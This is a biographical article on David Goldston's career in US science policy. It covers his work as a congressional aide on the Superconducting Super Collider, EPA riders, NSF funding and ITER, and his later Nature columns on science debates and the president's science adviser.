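# David Goldston: a career in US science policy, from the House Science Committee to the MIT Washington Office

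## Background and first years as a congressional aide, 1983–2000

David Goldston is an American science-policy specialist who spent more than twenty years as a Republican aide in the US Congress, and then worked for an environmental group and for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The term "science policy" covers two activities: how a government funds and manages research, and how it uses scientific findings when it decides about something else, such as limits on air pollution. Goldston worked on both, and saw them from inside Congress, from an advocacy group that lobbied Congress and from a university that depended on federal money. In 2023 he co-wrote MIT's policy brief on governing artificial intelligence. His main posts were:

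- 1983–1985: press secretary to Representative Sherwood Boehlert, Republican of New York
- 1985–1994: staff member, Subcommittee on Science, Research and Technology, House of Representatives
- 1994–1995: project director, Council on Competitiveness
- 1995–2001: legislative director to Boehlert
- 2001–2006: chief of staff, House Committee on Science
- 2007–2009: columnist for the journal *Nature*; he also taught at Princeton and Harvard in these years
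- 2009–2017: director of government affairs, Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC)
- 2017–2025: director, MIT Washington Office

Sources disagree about when Goldston stopped directing the MIT office. *David Goldston*, a biography from the environmental certification body Green Seal, lists him as director until April 2026. But MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth (2025), wrote in *New vice president for government affairs* in October 2025 that he had stepped down that February. Her letter is better evidence because it came from his employer at the time.

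Goldston studied history. He earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell in 1978 and completed the coursework for a doctorate in American history at the University of Pennsylvania. NRDC (2009) dates the end of the coursework to 1993, which would mean he finished it while working for Congress.

Goldston arrived on Capitol Hill in 1983, the same year Boehlert entered Congress. Boehlert, who was born in Utica, in upstate New York, had run the offices of two local congressmen before winning a seat himself. He became one of the Republicans most closely associated with environmental law, starting with acid rain in the 1980s, and this often set him against his party's leaders. In *Boehlert brought science to the forefront on Capitol Hill* (2006), a Physics Today interview at his retirement, he said he was proud of the word "moderate" because he thought most thinking people rejected the extremes of both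 sides.

### How Congress divides the work

The House Committee on Science, as it was called from 1995 to 2006, oversees most federal civilian research. Its jurisdiction includes NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research, and the research programmes of the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It began in 1959 as a committee on space flight. According to the committee's own *A History of the Committee on Science and Technology*, the House added energy, environmental and atmospheric research to the committee's jurisdiction in 1974, along with a "special oversight" function that no other standing committee had.

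In Congress, committees such as Science write authorization bills, which set up programmes and cap their spending. Separate appropriations committees decide how much money those programmes receive. A committee such as Science can therefore oversee an agency without deciding its funding. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) said of a Science Committee hearing in 1993 that it allowed a public exchange of ideas, but that "the appropriations committees are where the money is".

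Congressional staff work either for a committee or for an individual member. Committee staff prepare hearings, draft bills and follow the agencies in the committee's field. Some work for the chairman and the majority party, others for the minority and its senior member, the "ranking" member. A member's personal staff cover every subject that comes to a vote. The press secretary handles reporters, and the legislative director manages the member's work on bills and votes. Goldston did all of these jobs for Boehlert or under him. Until 1995 he did them in the minority party, whose members could not set the agenda and had to seek votes from the other party.

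### The subcommittee and the Super Collider

Goldston joined the subcommittee's staff in 1985. An official biography, OSTI's *David J. Goldston*, says he oversaw the programmes of the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, and directed Boehlert's efforts to shut down the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). The SSC was a particle accelerator being built in a 54-mile circular tunnel in Texas. Its collision energy would have been far higher than that of the Large Hadron Collider, built later in Europe.

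Goldston described the campaign in a 1997 oral history. According to Will Thomas's summary of that account in *The Superconducting Super Collider* (2025), Boehlert kept the project under strict oversight and worked to reduce its support among other members. His position as the ranking Republican on the committee's investigations subcommittee gave him a platform for this, and its Democratic chairman, Howard Wolpe, shared his doubts. At a hearing in May 1991, Boehlert accused the Energy Department of "clever evasions, wishful thinking, erroneous arithmetic, broken promises and outright lies" (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

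In 1992 the House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), but the conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate spending bills restored it with $517 million. AIP's *SSC Critics Continue Opposition* (1993) reports that the House voted against the collider again the next year, by 280 to 150, and that opponents were looking for a way to keep conferees from restoring it a second time. Boehlert, the Democrat Jim Slattery and 115 colleagues asked the Speaker to appoint opponents of the collider to the conference. According to AIP's *Battle Over SSC in House Heating Up* (1993), the Speaker was about to refuse. The opponents therefore returned to the House floor, and on 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send its conferees back with instructions to terminate the project, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993). The government had by then spent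 about $2 billion of a projected $11 billion and dug 11 miles of tunnel, according to *House of Representatives*, a Los Angeles Times summary of roll-call votes.

At a physicists' meeting in 2001, Goldston explained why he thought the Superconducting Super Collider had failed, according to Jordan Raddick's report in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The cost estimate had risen from $5.9 billion in 1989 to nearly $11 billion in 1993, and Goldston said the increases made the project look out of control just when Congress wanted to cut the deficit. He said physicists who feared for the budgets of their own fields had also influenced members of Congress. He thought the Energy Department had never been serious about foreign partners, and cited its neglect of a site that New York had proposed on the Canadian border.

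Not everyone accepted this. Thomas Kirk, who had been deputy director of the SSC laboratory during its closure, told the same meeting that other large projects had doubled in cost and survived. George Brown, the Democrat who chaired the full committee and supported the collider, doubted that complaints about management had changed many votes, and blamed the lack of foreign money. Boehlert may also have had a local motive, since New York had wanted the collider and lost it. Goldston maintained in the oral history that Boehlert simply thought the project was not worth its price. The margin of 139 votes was too large for any one member's motives to explain, and concern about the deficit probably mattered more than any aide's campaign. Boehlert's side did contribute persistence and a procedure for keeping the House's vote from being reversed in conference.

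### "Endless Frontier, Limited Resources"

Goldston left the subcommittee in 1994 to manage a study for the Council on Competitiveness, a private group of leaders from business, universities and labour. The study started from the same shortage of money that had helped to kill the collider. The Council published it as *Endless Frontier, Limited Resources* in April 1996, after Goldston had returned to work for Boehlert. He directed the work, but the conclusions are the Council's and may not match his own on every point.

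The title alludes to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush that became the classic case for federal support of research. After the Cold War, that case had to be made anew. According to the Council's figures, which the Congressional Research Service summarised in 1997, US spending on research and development had fallen from 2.8 per cent of gross domestic product in 1986 to 2.4 per cent in 1995. Federal support, adjusted for inflation, had peaked in 1989, and private support had been roughly flat since 1988. Companies were closing central laboratories and moving towards work with a quicker return. Research was spreading to more countries, and new products increasingly needed teams from several disciplines.

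President Clinton wanted to expand programmes that shared the cost of new commercial technology with companies, and many in the new Republican majority wanted to abolish them. Much of the argument depended on the difference between basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake, and applied research, which has a use in view. Many people thought the government was responsible for basic research and industry for applied research. The Council thought this distinction was out of date and rejected the "linear model", in which discovery leads in orderly steps to application and then to a product. It proposed to sort research by how long it takes and how likely it is to fail.

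AIP's *Council Report Finds Endless Opportunities But Limited Resources* (1996) describes the scheme. Industry is mainly responsible for low-risk work that could reach the market in one to three years. Industry and government share medium-risk work that takes four to seven years. Universities and government take on long-term, high-risk research, whether or not it has an intended practical use. Public funding then depends on whether the country needs the research and whether anyone would do it without the government. Under this test, a federal programme is not improper merely because a company might find its results useful, which was the point the parties disputed.

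The practical advice followed from the shortage of funds. Each sector should concentrate on what it does best and form partnerships for the rest. The government should:

- keep up its investment in university research, without necessarily adding programmes (its share of universities' research support had fallen from 70 per cent in 1970 to 53 per cent in 1993);
- narrow the missions of the federal laboratories, which took a third of federal research spending;
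- make the tax credit for research permanent, and cut regulations that raise the cost of innovation, including some on clinical trials.

Industry should put more money into research, and universities should review policies, particularly on intellectual property, that got in the way of partnerships.

The report is stronger on how to classify research than on what to give up. The savings would have had to come from the federal laboratories, but the Council offered no specific plan for them and admitted that its suggestions were old and that nobody had agreed on how to carry them out. Its classification did reach Goldston's old committee, through a paper the committee had requested for its own study of science policy. In that paper, *Some Perspectives on the Changing Role of the U.S. Government*, William Boesman (1998) listed sorting by time and risk as one of several possible replacements for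 the old categories.

### The moderates and the EPA riders

Goldston returned to the House in 1995, after the Republicans had won a majority there for the first time in forty years. Boehlert now chaired a subcommittee on water resources and the environment, outside the Science Committee. As legislative director, Goldston ran the legislative and press operations of Boehlert's office and was his top environmental aide. The new majority gave Boehlert influence, but its leaders wanted to cut back environmental regulation and he did not.

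The fight over the EPA's budget that summer shows what a small group could do. The House was considering H.R. 2099, a bill to fund the EPA along with housing, veterans' and other programmes, which would have cut the agency's budget by a third. It also carried seventeen "riders", provisions that change policy through a spending bill, which barred the EPA from spending money on particular tasks. Among other things, they would have stopped the agency from enforcing wetlands protection and limits on sewage overflows, blocked standards for arsenic and radon in drinking water, and exempted oil refineries from rules on toxic air pollution.

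Boehlert and Louis Stokes, an Ohio Democrat, offered an amendment to strike all seventeen. It passed by 212 votes to 206 on 28 July 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *House Upholds EPA's Powers in a Surprise Vote* (1995) reported that 51 Republicans voted for it, most of them moderates. If three of them had voted with their leaders instead, the amendment would have failed on a 209–209 tie.

The leadership reversed the result three days later, on 31 July. The first vote had taken place in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which the House debates amendments, and members may demand a second vote on an adopted amendment when the House sits formally again. This time the amendment failed on a 210–210 tie, and the riders stayed in the bill. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group that scores members' votes, calls this a procedural manoeuvre in *Crippling the EPA I*.

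The moderates tried again in the autumn with a procedural move similar to the one that had ended the collider. The Senate had struck the riders from its version, and on 2 November Stokes moved to instruct the House's conferees to accept that change. In the debate, the Republican moderates relied little on partisan attacks, or even on the merits of each rule (Congressional Record, 1995). Marge Roukema of New Jersey and Constance Morella of Maryland attacked the riders' effects, but both also insisted that changes to environmental law belonged to the authorizing committees. Boehlert conceded that "a number of these riders are meritorious in terms of their objective", but objected that they had not gone through open hearings. He reminded his party that it had spent forty years in the minority objecting when Democrats did the same thing. This shrewd argument gave Republicans a reason to vote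 against the leadership without voting against deregulation. It also suited Boehlert, whose own subcommittee dealt with water pollution law.

Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, defended the riders, arguing that they kept the EPA within its legal authority and made it use current data, and that any bill was a proper place to correct abuses. Joe Barton, also of Texas, said that his oversight subcommittee had in fact held extensive hearings on many of the issues. Others wanted to judge the provisions one at a time. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, replied that seventeen separate votes would give lobbyists seventeen chances to win a vote. The motion passed 227 to 194, according to LCV's *Crippling the EPA II*, and President Clinton vetoed the bill on 18 December.

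The dispute continued into 1996. LCV's *1996 Scorecard Vote* records that the Appropriations Committee put most of the riders into a combined spending bill, which the House passed that March by 209 votes to 206. When NRDC hired Goldston in 2009, it described Boehlert's coalition as "pivotal" in blocking environmental rollbacks. NRDC was praising a new employee and had been on the same side in 1995, but the word is accurate for the July vote. Over the whole dispute, the moderates were a necessary part of a larger opposition that also included the other House members who cast most of the winning votes, the Senate and a president willing to use his veto.

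Goldston's own contribution is harder to determine, because the debates and newspaper reports name members but not their aides, and his biographies describe his responsibilities without crediting him with any particular tactic or vote. NRDC also lists clean air, forestry and endangered species among the issues he worked on in these years. He remained legislative director until January 2001, when Boehlert became chairman of the Science Committee and brought him over to run its staff.

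## Running the House Science Committee staff, 2001–2006

Boehlert became chairman of the Science Committee on 4 January 2001, and four days later Goldston took charge of its staff of about 40. House Republicans had limited their chairmen to three terms, so the two men could expect six years at most. The committee oversaw NASA, the NSF and most other federal civilian research, but it had little influence in the House. In Physics Today's *Boehlert Seeks Stronger Voice for Science on Capitol Hill* (2001), Boehlert recalled that after Republicans won the majority in 1994, some of them had talked of abolishing it. He wanted the White House to think of his committee when dealing with schools, energy or the environment, which it had rarely done.

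### What a chief of staff decides

Goldston's two deputies were Scott Giles, who had handled oversight of the NSF for a Senate committee, and Ben Grumbles, a lawyer from Boehlert's old water subcommittee. The House Committee on Science announced their appointments in *Rep. Boehlert Announces Top Science Committee Staff*, which lists Goldston as the press contact. Below them, each subcommittee had its own director and specialists. Roll Call's *Science Committee Experiments With Staff Changes*, from October 2005, lists staff with doctorates in computational physics, environmental microbiology and chemistry. Other staff were leaving for NASA, the weather and oceans agency NOAA and the White House science office, so the committee had former colleagues inside the agencies it questioned.

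The chief of staff of a committee divides up the work, proposes subjects and witnesses for hearings, and negotiates the wording of bills with the minority, the Senate and the administration. He also speaks for the chairman to people outside Congress. His authority comes from the chairman, who calls the hearings, chooses which bills to take up, signs the letters and makes the final hiring decisions. The members vote on amendments and on whether to send a bill to the House, and the majority's leaders decide whether the House will consider it. Goldston could shape a deal, but it needed Boehlert's approval and the members' votes.

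### The committee's laws and the money behind them

Boehlert had planned to concentrate on energy, education and the environment. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that, according to the official history by the House Committee on Science and Technology. The committee held hearings on the collapse of the World Trade Center and worked for the National Construction Safety Team Act of October 2002, which made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for investigating building failures. It also worked on the research provisions of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. Its own bill on voting machine standards failed, but Congress included parts of it in the Help America Vote Act of 2002. Small committees often legislate by getting their text into someone else's larger bill.

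The most ambitious spending law of the period concerned the NSF. Senators had been proposing to double federal research budgets since 1997, but no broad bill to do so had moved in the House. In the 2001 interview, Boehlert called doubling "a magic figure just pulled out of the sky", but he moved a bill through his committee to raise the NSF's funding ceiling by 15 per cent in the first year. The House passed it by 397 votes to 25 on 5 June 2002.

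The White House had asked for an increase that amounted to about 3 per cent, according to AIP's *Congress Passes Bill Authorizing Doubling of NSF Budget* (2002), and it objected to a five-year commitment. It had the bill held up in the Senate until the House and Senate committee staffs, working long hours, produced a compromise. Goldston ran one of those staffs, though AIP credits no individual. The negotiators removed "doubling" from the title. Under Congress's *National Science Foundation Authorization Act of 2002*, the ceilings for the last two years also applied only if Congress found that the foundation was making progress on management goals such as better financial performance. President Bush signed the act on 19 December, and NSF (2002) noted in its summary that the act provided no funds.

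The table sets the ceilings beside what the foundation then received, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Ceiling in the 2002 act | NSF's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 2005 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

In the first year, appropriators came close to the amount the act authorized. The House Appropriations Committee approved a 12.8 per cent increase in October 2002, and Congress settled on about 11 per cent. After that the budget hardly changed, and over the five years the foundation received nearly $10 billion less than the act allowed. The management conditions the White House had insisted on never mattered, because the 2007 budget was still below the 2004 ceiling.

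The act's other provisions lasted better than its spending levels. AIP's *Provisions of New NSF Authorization Bill* (2002) notes that the spending levels filled only five of the act's 92 pages. Other provisions required the foundation to rank its proposed large facilities by priority and opened its governing board's meetings to the public. An authorizing committee can make such changes without waiting for an appropriation.

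The Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which Bush signed in November 2002, had a similar history on a smaller scale. It authorized about $900 million over five years for research and training through the NSF and NIST. Early in 2005, a presidential advisory committee on information technology still judged civilian cybersecurity research badly underfunded and recommended giving the NSF another $90 million a year for it.

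Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, did better. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003 authorized $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. In 2005, the first year it covered, the NSF spent about $335 million on the field, 87 per cent of the $385 million authorized. The foundation as a whole received 74 per cent of its authorized funding that year. The most likely reason for the difference is that the White House already had a nanotechnology initiative and kept requesting money for it, since appropriators followed the committee most closely where the president wanted the same thing.

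The committee seems to have drawn that lesson. In 2005 it asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, what the United States needed to do to stay competitive. Business leaders took part in the resulting report, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, and Boehlert thought the administration listened to them. He told Physics Today that when the White House budget director asked where the money would come from, he suggested the Pentagon. In early 2006 Bush proposed doubling the budgets of the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science over ten years. At a budget hearing, Boehlert welcomed the plan as a cause for celebration. But that December Congress gave up on most of its 2007 spending bills, and the America COMPETES Act, which authorized much of the programme, did not pass until August 2007, under a Democratic majority.

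### ITER and the committee's leverage

Goldston's remarks about ITER in September 2005 show how a committee with no money of its own could still try to direct spending. ITER is an international reactor in France designed to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The United States expected to contribute more than $1 billion, and some American fusion scientists assumed this money would be added to their existing research budget.

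Goldston said a proposed $1 billion commitment to a fusion project was "just not affordable," according to AIP's *Chief of Majority Staff for Science Committee Offers Views on Upcoming S&T Issues* (2005). Even spread over ten years, it would take $100 million a year, when the whole fusion programme received less than $300 million. Goldston expected no large increase for the Office of Science, which funded the programme. He thought the Energy Department was right to set priorities, and he wanted fusion scientists to agree on what they would give up before the government signed anything. If they did not, he warned, "we will try and kill that project."

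Goldston was repeating his chairman's position. Boehlert had told the House in May that the domestic programme could not be "held harmless" if ITER went ahead, and that he would do all he could to keep the United States out of an agreement if nobody would make the necessary sacrifices. The threat was meant to make scientists choose between ITER and an intact domestic programme, a choice they hoped to avoid. Boehlert did not object to ITER as a type of project. In 2001 he had explained that he supported the Large Hadron Collider and opposed the Superconducting Super Collider because the European machine was truly international, as ITER was.

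Only the appropriators could refuse ITER its money, and by Boehlert's account they seemed to side with the scientists. The committee could write conditions into an authorization bill, question officials in public and seek votes against the project on the House floor. Physicists had reason to take Goldston seriously because he had helped to end a much larger machine through a floor vote. But the threat was most useful if he did not have to carry it out, because a floor fight would have set the committee against the administration and might have shown that the committee lacked the votes.

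It never came to that, and the partners signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. By then, contrary to Goldston's forecast, the president had requested 14 per cent more for the Office of Science's research, according to the budget table in Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2006). That request made it easier to believe that ITER and the domestic programme could both be fully funded. Congress then provided less than he requested, and in December 2007 it gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million requested for the coming year. Goldston had been right that a commitment without a plan to pay for it was fragile, though the appropriators made the cut.

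### The dispute with Joe Barton

In 2005 Boehlert came into open conflict with a fellow Republican, Joe Barton, who had defended the EPA riders ten years earlier and now chaired the Committee on Energy and Commerce. That June Barton and a subcommittee chairman, Ed Whitfield, wrote to the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes to demand their data, their computer code and details of their funding throughout their careers. The three had used tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence to estimate past temperatures, and had concluded that the late twentieth century was probably the warmest period in a thousand years. Two Canadian critics disputed their statistics.

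Part of Barton's demand was reasonable, since governments were citing the work, public money had supported it, and other researchers needed the data and methods to check it. But a scientist's complete funding history doesn't help settle a question about statistics. Boehlert wrote to Barton in July that the investigation was illegitimate and seemed intended to intimidate the scientists. The Science Committee had jurisdiction over environmental research, but Boehlert could not order another chairman to drop an inquiry. He instead embarrassed Barton and asked the National Academies, which had more scientific authority than either committee, to review the evidence.

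In June 2006, the Academies' panel reported high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, and less confidence in estimates for the centuries before 1600. It found the same claim plausible for the past thousand years, but thought the uncertainties too large to support firm statements about single years or decades. The panel accepted some of the criticism of the statistics but judged that it made little difference to the main result. Barton had meanwhile asked a statistician, Edward Wegman, for a separate report, which was more critical of the original method. The Academies' panel had also examined other evidence that supported the conclusion, so a fault in the original analysis did not refute it.

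Boehlert stepped in again in January 2006, when James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, said that officials were trying to control his public statements. AIP's *Boehlert Seeks Policy Clarification Regarding NASA Climate Scientists* (2006) quotes Boehlert's letter to the head of NASA, which said the agency was "clearly doing something wrong" if its scientists felt intimidated. Boehlert took the public position in these disputes. A chairman's staff ordinarily prepares such letters, but that is not evidence of what Goldston himself wrote or advised.

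### The exchange with Robert Palmer

In July 2005, during Boehlert's dispute with Barton, Goldston's former Democratic counterpart, Robert Palmer, argued that Congress had largely stopped doing its job. Palmer, the committee's Democratic staff director from 1993 to 2004, made the case in *Science Policy*, an essay in *Ogmius*, the newsletter of a science-policy centre at the University of Colorado. He traced the trouble to the late 1980s, when Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker, set out to fight Democrats on everything, including science. Palmer wrote that Congress had enacted only one law authorizing NASA's programmes since 1990. He said that Republican leaders were now funding Bush's plan to return to the moon through private deals and making environmental policy through riders, and that a Republican Congress carried out "virtually none" of the oversight that a Republican administration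 needed.

Goldston replied in the winter issue with "Science Policy: The Year Ahead". The editors of *Ogmius* called his view upbeat. He based it on the range of questions that interested Congress, including technologies to reduce dependence on foreign oil and limit the effects of climate change, new rules on fine-particle pollution, and the balance between science and security. He also discussed risk assessment guidelines that the White House budget office had proposed for federal agencies.

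The two men disagreed less about causes than this suggests. In *Some Thoughts on Politics and Science*, an essay from the end of his time at the committee, Goldston also argued that long-term political trends mattered more than the conduct of one administration. Both also saw that science was a weak political cause. AIP's *Policy Insiders on Political Involvement in 2004* (2004) reports that at a seminar that December, Palmer recalled that Goldston thought it "miraculous" that research got the money it did, since it neither helped nor hurt candidates. Palmer was more worried. Congress had just cut the NSF's budget, and he suspected that this was punishment for scientists' part in that year's presidential campaign. He admitted that the timing might be a coincidence, and a tight budget would explain much of the cut.

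In September 2005, Goldston said that the House and Senate would settle their differences over a new NASA authorization bill. They did, and Bush signed it on 30 December. Congress had now held the open vote on the moon programme that Palmer had said it was avoiding.

Palmer's charge about oversight was too sweeping for the Science Committee, which had investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and pressed NOAA over a troubled weather-satellite programme. ESA's *Special Issue* (2006) described Boehlert and the senior Democrat, Bart Gordon, working with NASA and NOAA to revise their media policies after the reports of censorship. But Palmer was writing about Congress as a whole, and Boehlert was an unusual Republican chairman. Even his committee held fewer hearings than it once had. According to its official history, it held an average of 85 in each two-year Congress under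 Boehlert and his two Republican predecessors, compared with 174 in the last two Congresses under the Democrats. The number of hearings is a crude measure, since one serious inquiry can be worth many routine sessions, and Republicans had cut committee staffs by a third in 1995.

In October 2006 the EPA tightened its daily limit on fine-particle pollution, or soot, but left the annual limit unchanged, against the advice of its scientific advisers. *Politics in Science* (2006), from the Center for Effective Government, criticized the decision. A federal court sent the annual limit back to the agency in 2009. In January 2007 a National Academies panel called the budget office's guidelines on risk assessment fundamentally flawed, and the office abandoned them. Both corrections came from outside Congress. Goldston was right that members were interested in energy technology, but the main laws came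 in 2007, after his party had lost its majority.

Boehlert told Physics Today in 2006 that he saw no effort "from on high" to muzzle scientists, but that he did see a conscious effort in the administration to question science and, in some instances, an attempt to ignore it. He retired from Congress at the end of the year, and Goldston left the committee with him.

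## Columnist, teacher and environmental advocate, 2007–2017

Goldston spent the next two and a half years teaching and writing. He lectured at Princeton in 2007 and at Harvard's Center for the Environment in 2008 and 2009, according to Georgetown University's *Dr. David Goldston, Energy Policy Scholar*. From 2007 to November 2009 he also wrote "Party of One", a monthly column on science policy for *Nature*. A Keystone Policy Center biography also lists courses at the University of California and about ten years as an adjunct professor at Georgetown. He wrote a chapter for *The Science of Science Policy* (2011), a handbook for researchers trying to measure what public research spending achieves.

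In his columns, Goldston often criticized scientists. He thought they misread politics and, above all, that they expected science to settle disputes about values and money.

### Can science set a limit on smog?

In March 2008 the EPA tightened its national limits on ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The Clean Air Act requires a primary limit to protect health and a secondary one to protect "public welfare", which includes crops and forests. EPA administrator Stephen Johnson lowered the primary limit from 84 parts per billion to 75, although the agency's outside scientific advisers had recommended 60 to 70. The Washington Post then reported that President Bush had personally intervened to weaken the new rules just before the agency announced them.

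Goldston's column *Hazy reasoning behind clean air* (2008) began with a comment by Carol Browner, who had run the EPA under President Clinton, that the law committed the government to "let the science tell us what to do". Goldston replied that science alone could not determine how to write a regulation. The EPA's science panel had found high uncertainties in the quantitative evidence, and how to act under uncertainty is a policy question. Researchers can estimate how much illness a given level of ozone causes and how reliable that estimate is, but they cannot determine from the data how reliable it must be before the government acts on it. Goldston thought the real argument was about which uncertainties the country would tolerate in making a decision.

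NRDC, which hired him the following year, took nearly the opposite view. Its *Science Decider in Chief* argued that the president had overruled the secondary limit, which the law leaves to the EPA administrator to set. It added that a unanimous Supreme Court had required the agency to base such limits on science alone, without regard to cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Sidelines Science in Regulating Ozone* quotes Rogene Henderson, who chaired the advisory panel, as saying policy makers had "wandered into scientific issues and they did not do it well".

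Goldston was right on the narrower point. Even with cost excluded, the administrator must judge how much protection is enough, and no measurement can settle that. Roger McClellan, a toxicologist who had once chaired the advisory panel, later told the House Science Committee that the panel's recommendation of 60 to 70 blended science and policy judgment. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Rays of Sunshine*, which sympathised with the advisers, also conceded that science could not be the only basis for a limit, because the Act calls for an "adequate margin of safety".

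But if the limit is a policy choice, someone still needs the authority to make it. NRDC's legal complaint was that Congress had given the choice to the administrator and the president had taken it, and Goldston's argument does not answer that complaint. The same conflict arose in the next administration. In January 2010 Obama's EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, moved to lower the limit to between 60 and 70, and in 2011 Obama had her withdraw the plan.

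### The case against a science debate

Goldston had used the same distinction that February against Science Debate 2008, a popular campaign for a televised debate on science between the presidential candidates. Its backers included 21 Nobel laureates and more than 12,000 scientists and business leaders, according to PBS NewsHour's *Scientists, Journalists Push for Science-based Election Debate* (2008).

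He objected mainly that most of the proposed topics were not really scientific. Whether people are changing the climate is a question for science, but what to do about it is also a question of economics and ethics. He argued that each candidate at a "science debate" would claim to have science on his side, and that the format would encourage voters to think science could show who was right. He wrote that this confusion had already helped turn science into "a political football", in a passage quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Doubts on ScienceDebate2008 from Nature*.

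Supporters also hoped that a debate would bring in research money. "More attention doesn't always translate into more money," Goldston answered, according to LabLit's *David Goldston on debating science*. A reader's summary of the column, *A second thought* (2008), gives his examples. The NSF had grown at a moderate, healthy rate in relative peace, while Congress and the public watched NASA closely. Political pressure had doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, between 1998 and 2003. The field then grew so large that its researchers were soon short of money again.

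The medical example is good, but the NSF example is weaker. As Goldston knew from his own committee's work, the foundation's budget had stalled after 2004, so being left alone had not brought it much money either.

He also doubted that candidates who understood science would be more generous to it, because a politician can reject evolution and still vote for biology research. He advised scientists to lobby Congress and talk to the candidates, which many considered beneath them. Nature's *Science debate* (2008), a press release for the column, quotes him calling faith in the debate "more magical thinking than scientific".

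Goldston's complaint was that a debate would do no good, but the organisers mostly answered the claim that it would never happen. One of them, the journalist Chris Mooney, gave "Ignore the Naysayers" as the campaign's first lesson in *ScienceDebate2008*, and in Discover's *Yo, Pundits* he attacked a think-tank fellow who had made that prediction. The organisers' plans even supported part of Goldston's case, since they had promised PBS NewsHour that the questions would be about policy and would not be a science quiz. Other supporters had a better reply, which was that any televised debate can confuse poorly informed viewers and that publicly funded research should be justified in public.

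The candidates never held the debate, but Barack Obama and John McCain both gave written answers to 14 questions. Two of the founders, Shawn Otto and Sheril Kirshenbaum, described the answers in *Science on the Campaign Trail*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Obama planned to double the budgets of the research agencies, while McCain preferred tax credits and prizes. Obama also discussed international action on climate change, which McCain did not. These were differences of policy, as Goldston had predicted, but they were also useful to voters.

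Otto and Kirshenbaum also cited a count of the questions that five leading television interviewers had asked the candidates by late January 2008. Of 2,975 questions, six mentioned climate change or global warming. Goldston agreed that candidates should discuss climate and energy. According to *A second thought*, he wanted one of the ordinary presidential debates to cover how a president should use science, but this would have depended on the same journalists and so offered little remedy for the lack of questions.

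In March 2008 Goldston wrote about religion, after moderating a panel on how to talk to the public about evolution. Some panellists wanted to borrow religious language, for instance by describing life's "design" as the product of evolution. Others wanted to stress medical benefits. Goldston thought both worth trying, but said the panel had avoided the awkward fact that discoveries can undermine religious beliefs. He expected genetics and neuroscience to cause more trouble than evolution, because they were close to a picture of human beings as "all machine and no ghost". The blog post *Science, Religion, and Framing* (2008) welcomed this point but objected to his closing suggestion that even atheists might come to long for theological guidance on what was moral. The blogger's reply, that atheists had long managed without it, is a fair response to a passing remark but doesn't address his main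 argument.

### Does the science adviser's title matter?

The president's science adviser also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Clinton's advisers had the added title of "assistant to the president", which supposedly brings direct access to him, but George W. Bush withheld it from his adviser, the physicist John Marburger. During the 2008 campaign, two Washington research centres urged the next president to raise the adviser's standing again, and in October 178 organisations asked for the adviser to have cabinet rank, according to Physics Today's *Obama is urged to quickly appoint science adviser* (2008).

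Goldston asked whether anyone could name a decision that would have gone differently if Marburger had held the title. He thought the fuss showed scientists' "hypersensitivity to perceived slights" and almost nothing about how government works. He argued that scientists assume such decisions reflect a president's attitude to science, when the motive is often broader.

Goldston suspected that concerns about secrecy affected which title a president gave his science adviser. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy answers to Congress, while an assistant to the president gives confidential advice. If one person held both posts, Congress might use its authority over the director to demand details of that advice. Goldston's old committee, the House Science Committee, had once almost lost a witness, the co-chairman of the president's science council, because he counted as a confidential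 adviser. Goldston concluded that a candidate's views on government secrecy might predict the adviser's title better than the candidate's views on science.

A blogger at Science 2.0 objected that Goldston assumed scientists cared only about funding. The passages the blogger quotes do not support this. Goldston wrote that a well-known adviser with good access to the president would not keep scientists "happy for the next four years", and did not mention money there. The blogger also argued that a trusted scientist might have changed Bush's decisions on subjects including missile defence, climate satellites, biofuels and EPA rules, and pointed out that presidents have economists to advise them on the economy.

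These points make a good case for having a science adviser, which Goldston did not dispute. He told PBS NewsHour's *Researchers Hope Obama Team Will Reinvigorate Role of Science Adviser* (2008) that the job of coordinating the science agencies was "mundane but critical". But his question was about the title, and the blogger named no decision that the title would have changed, so the objection does not answer it. The objection does expose a weakness in his question, since outsiders rarely learn what a president would have done after a meeting that never took place.

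John Gibbons, who was science adviser under Clinton, told Physics Today that the title gave him the authority to summon cabinet-level officials. He used it to set up a joint project with carmakers on efficient cars, and it helped him persuade several agencies to agree to declassify the global positioning system. His successor, Neal Lane, said officials without the title had to go through their superiors to reach the president.

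Gibbons had a stake in the standing of his old post, but his specific examples are the best evidence against Goldston's argument. Marburger, who endorsed the column, had just as much reason to say that the title made no difference. The delay in appointing Marburger may have mattered more than his title. The Senate did not confirm him until October 2001, after Bush had announced his positions on stem cells and climate change.

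Obama gave the title to his own adviser, John Holdren. *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, still listed what rank the adviser should hold as an issue for Congress.

### How ocean acidification reached Congress

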